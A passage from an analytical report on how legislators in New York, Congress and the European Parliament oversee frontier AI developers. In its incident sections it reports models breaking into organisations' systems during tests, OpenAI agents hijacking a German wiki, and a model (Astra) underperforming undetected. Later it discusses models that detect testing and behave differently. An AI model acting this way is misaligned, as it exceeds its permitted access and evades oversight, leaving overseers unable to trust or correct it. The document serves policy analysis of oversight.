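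A stricter version might have been: "If an evaluator chosen by the government reports that your safeguards didn't stop its testers, will you delay the release until the evaluator has checked the fix?" A witness could answer yes or no, and anyone could later see whether the company had kept its word.

Menin also asked the companies to estimate the worst-case risk. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of those was acceptable. But if a 1% risk is unacceptable, her company needs some reason to believe its risk is lower. Google's witness, Alice Friend, said that science couldn't yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks.

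Menin's conclusion that none of the four companies could quantify the risk was a little too strong. Anthropic's Logan Graham said his company had spent four years on the problem and published estimates of how likely it thought certain threats were. Legislators could compare those estimates with a limit if they set one.

The hearing lasted nearly ten hours, and former employees of the companies also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, said he thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI systems. His warning had helped lead elected representatives to hold the hearing and question a company.

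Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only company to stay away. Menin had subpoenaed it on 28 September, the first time she had used that power (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*). A SpaceX representative testified by video on 16 October, after the council threatened to go to a state court. Menin called the testimony "unacceptable" and not credible (EFE, *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*).

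Much of the second hearing was about sexualised images of women and children made without their consent. Menin said the company's Grok tool could produce such images using her own face within seconds. Catastrophic-risk testing does not cover these harms, but elected representatives gave them high priority when they could choose the subject.

In mid-October the New York City Council was considering ten AI bills, including requirements for outside validation and for people to be able to shut models down, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. A city can regulate the use of AI within its borders much more easily than it can stop a company in California from releasing a model to the rest of the world. The council's hearing may matter more than its bills, because other legislators can hold the companies to what their witnesses said.

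### Asking the government what it knows

Members of Congress also have to question the executive branch, which tests models and shares little of what it finds. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the two White House officials who oversee much of AI policy about the order that CAISI stop publishing its evaluations. He asked them to let the center keep its role alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

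Budd's reasons were mostly about competition. He argued that published evaluations help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. That argument could have appealed to an administration that worries more about China than about oversight, and the letter came from the president's own party, but the halt was still in place in November.

Democrats had no more success with a broader request. On 4 August five senators pressed the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging the national security risk of new models, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Kirsten Gillibrand's office. A month later the procedure for the voluntary reviews was still secret, and a non-profit was suing for its release.

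Congress funds CAISI, so it could make part of the money conditional on the center sending its evaluations to named committees within, say, 30 days of finishing them. The White House could legally ignore a letter from Budd, but it would have more trouble ignoring a condition in a spending act.

### The European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can invite a company to a hearing but can't force anyone to attend. In May, Anthropic declined to meet them and the EU's cybersecurity agency to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told MEPs at a committee hearing on 6 May that the office's talks with Anthropic had not produced access to the model. The hearing was useful because it showed legislators that their own regulator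 couldn't check what the company said about its most worrying model.

Anthropic appeared before the same committee on 14 July. MEPs had invited its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, told Politico the hearing made clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

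A technical employee may have been a better witness on testing than a policy executive. But MEPs asked mostly about politics and security, including how Anthropic would protect European users and whether Washington could cut them off again, as it had in June. Greenberg reported that about 150 organisations were using Mythos to look for weaknesses and had found more than 10,000 weaknesses in a month. MEPs learned little about how Anthropic had decided to release the model or what its tests could have missed.

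About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It is unclear whether the company knew this on 14 July. It would have been worth asking an open question about unauthorised actions and seeking a promise to correct the answer if new facts emerged.

MEPs, like the public, learned of the Hugging Face intrusion through the companies' own posts. In September they again depended on others, this time outside researchers, who found that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in May or June and posted on it more than 18,000 times. According to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, OpenAI had known for weeks but acknowledged the incident, in a social media post, only after the researchers had made it public. The Commission then said it had received a formal incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when.

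Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, objected to relying on "corporate self-reporting" and wanted the AI Office to use its powers to get access to models and test them. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who co-chairs the Parliament's AI working group with him, added that the office needed more staff and money. Parliament helps set the EU budget, so MEPs can act on McNamara's point themselves, but they have to persuade the Commission to act on Benifei's.

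### What the FRONTIER Act would send to Congress

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would no longer have to rely so heavily on letters. It would receive emergency orders against models, yearly reports on licensed verifiers, and reports that combine information from developers' incident reports.

Legislators could then see whether the problem was growing, which nobody in Congress could tell in 2026. Senator Andy Kim pointed out at the September hearing that many incidents may never become public. But totals can hide which developers have the most incidents. Suppose six developers report 12 incidents in a year, nine of them from one developer. If the report omits companies' names, as California's will, legislators would see an average of two per developer and would not know which company to call to a hearing.

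For an ordinary release, Congress would still get only the same redacted report as everyone else. Adding one line to the bill would change this by letting the Under Secretary send the verifier's full report to two committees in confidence when the developer gets it.

### Overseers who know less than the companies

Even full reports help only people who can judge them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examined what happens to oversight as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. He compared six arrangements, from least to most capable system:

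1. software that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend;
2. the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI;
3. the EU AI Act;
4. international nuclear inspections, as an analogy;
5. the British AI institute's tests before release;
6. frontier developers' voluntary commitments.

Rost asked the same six questions about each, such as whether the people affected can challenge decisions and whether an outside body can correct or stop the system. He rated every answer strong, adequate, strained or failing, which gave 36 ratings. For accountability, he used three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe what the supervised party does, demand that it justify itself, and impose consequences.

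The FDA's arrangements scored "strong" on accountability. The agency reviews devices before they go on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, questions manufacturers through advisory committees, and can withdraw permission. The New York hearing fully met only the second of the three conditions. Council members could demand justifications, but they couldn't see the test records or punish a weak answer.

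Rost found that the reason for secrecy changed as systems became more capable. The sentencing software predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do. Outsiders can't check it mainly because its design is a trade secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. A frontier model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Disclosure then helps much less, because even accurate records of the test would be misleading.

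He also found that two qualities came under strain more consistently than the others: the authorities' ability to justify decisions in terms that the people affected could accept, and those people's ability to contest the decisions effectively. The ability to correct a system and to cope with failures seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed.

Rost offers his findings as hypotheses and acknowledges several limits. He devised the framework and gave all the ratings himself, so another analyst might disagree, especially on borderline cases. Six cases are too few to show what causes what. The voluntary commitments may perform badly because the models are hard to understand, or because companies wrote weak commitments. The nuclear case involves no AI system, and its place in the ranking is a matter of judgement.

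In 2026, most legislators wanted logs, unredacted reports and lists of incidents. These would help where a company is hiding something, but they would help less with a model that can underperform without its monitors noticing, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to. For that, legislators would need evidence on whether the developer's tests can detect when a model fails on purpose, and an independent team to repeat those tests.

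### Technical advice for legislators

Congress used to have an office that studied new technologies for its committees, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. By the 1990s it had a budget of roughly $20 million a year, and it produced about 750 studies in all.

The OTA's work on missile defence shows why an independent adviser matters. President Ronald Reagan wanted a space-based system to protect the country from nuclear missiles. In 1984 the OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and stood by it, so legislators voting on the funding had a technical opinion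 from outside the department that wanted to spend it.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics had also complained that its studies were slow, duplicated other agencies' work and leaned towards the Democrats. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it. The House voted for a small sum in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

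Several bodies do parts of the job today:

- The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members of Congress, including one on CAISI's agreements with developers, but it mostly summarises existing knowledge.
- The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that carries out technology assessments. It can get records from federal agencies much more easily than from private companies.
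- The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, impartial briefings for the British Parliament.
- A panel of MEPs commissions studies of new technologies for the European Parliament. The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office, not Parliament.

None of these bodies tests frontier models or routinely reads developers' unredacted test records. Members of Congress therefore depended in 2026 on METR and Apollo Research for independent explanations, and both organizations rely on developers for access to unreleased models. The testimony from Painter and Hobbhahn was probably the best available, but legislators had no advisers of their own who could tell them what developers had not let the two witnesses see.

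A revived OTA might not help much with individual releases. Its major studies often took a year or more, and OpenAI took four weeks to assess and release Astra. The office would be better suited to questions that don't change with each model, such as whether a developer's thresholds are reasonable, how many attempts a test needs, or how much delay a 5% limit would cause. Legislators could ask for that advice before writing a standard.

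For AI releases, a few staff with security clearances and experience testing models could read the confidential reports as they arrive and draft questions within days. They would also need legislators who will use the answers. AP reports that senators haven't yet decided whether to create a committee dedicated to AI, and that members of Congress disagree about which safety rules to pass. A senator who wants to pursue a suspicious test result may now have to persuade the chair of a disaster-management subcommittee to take it up.
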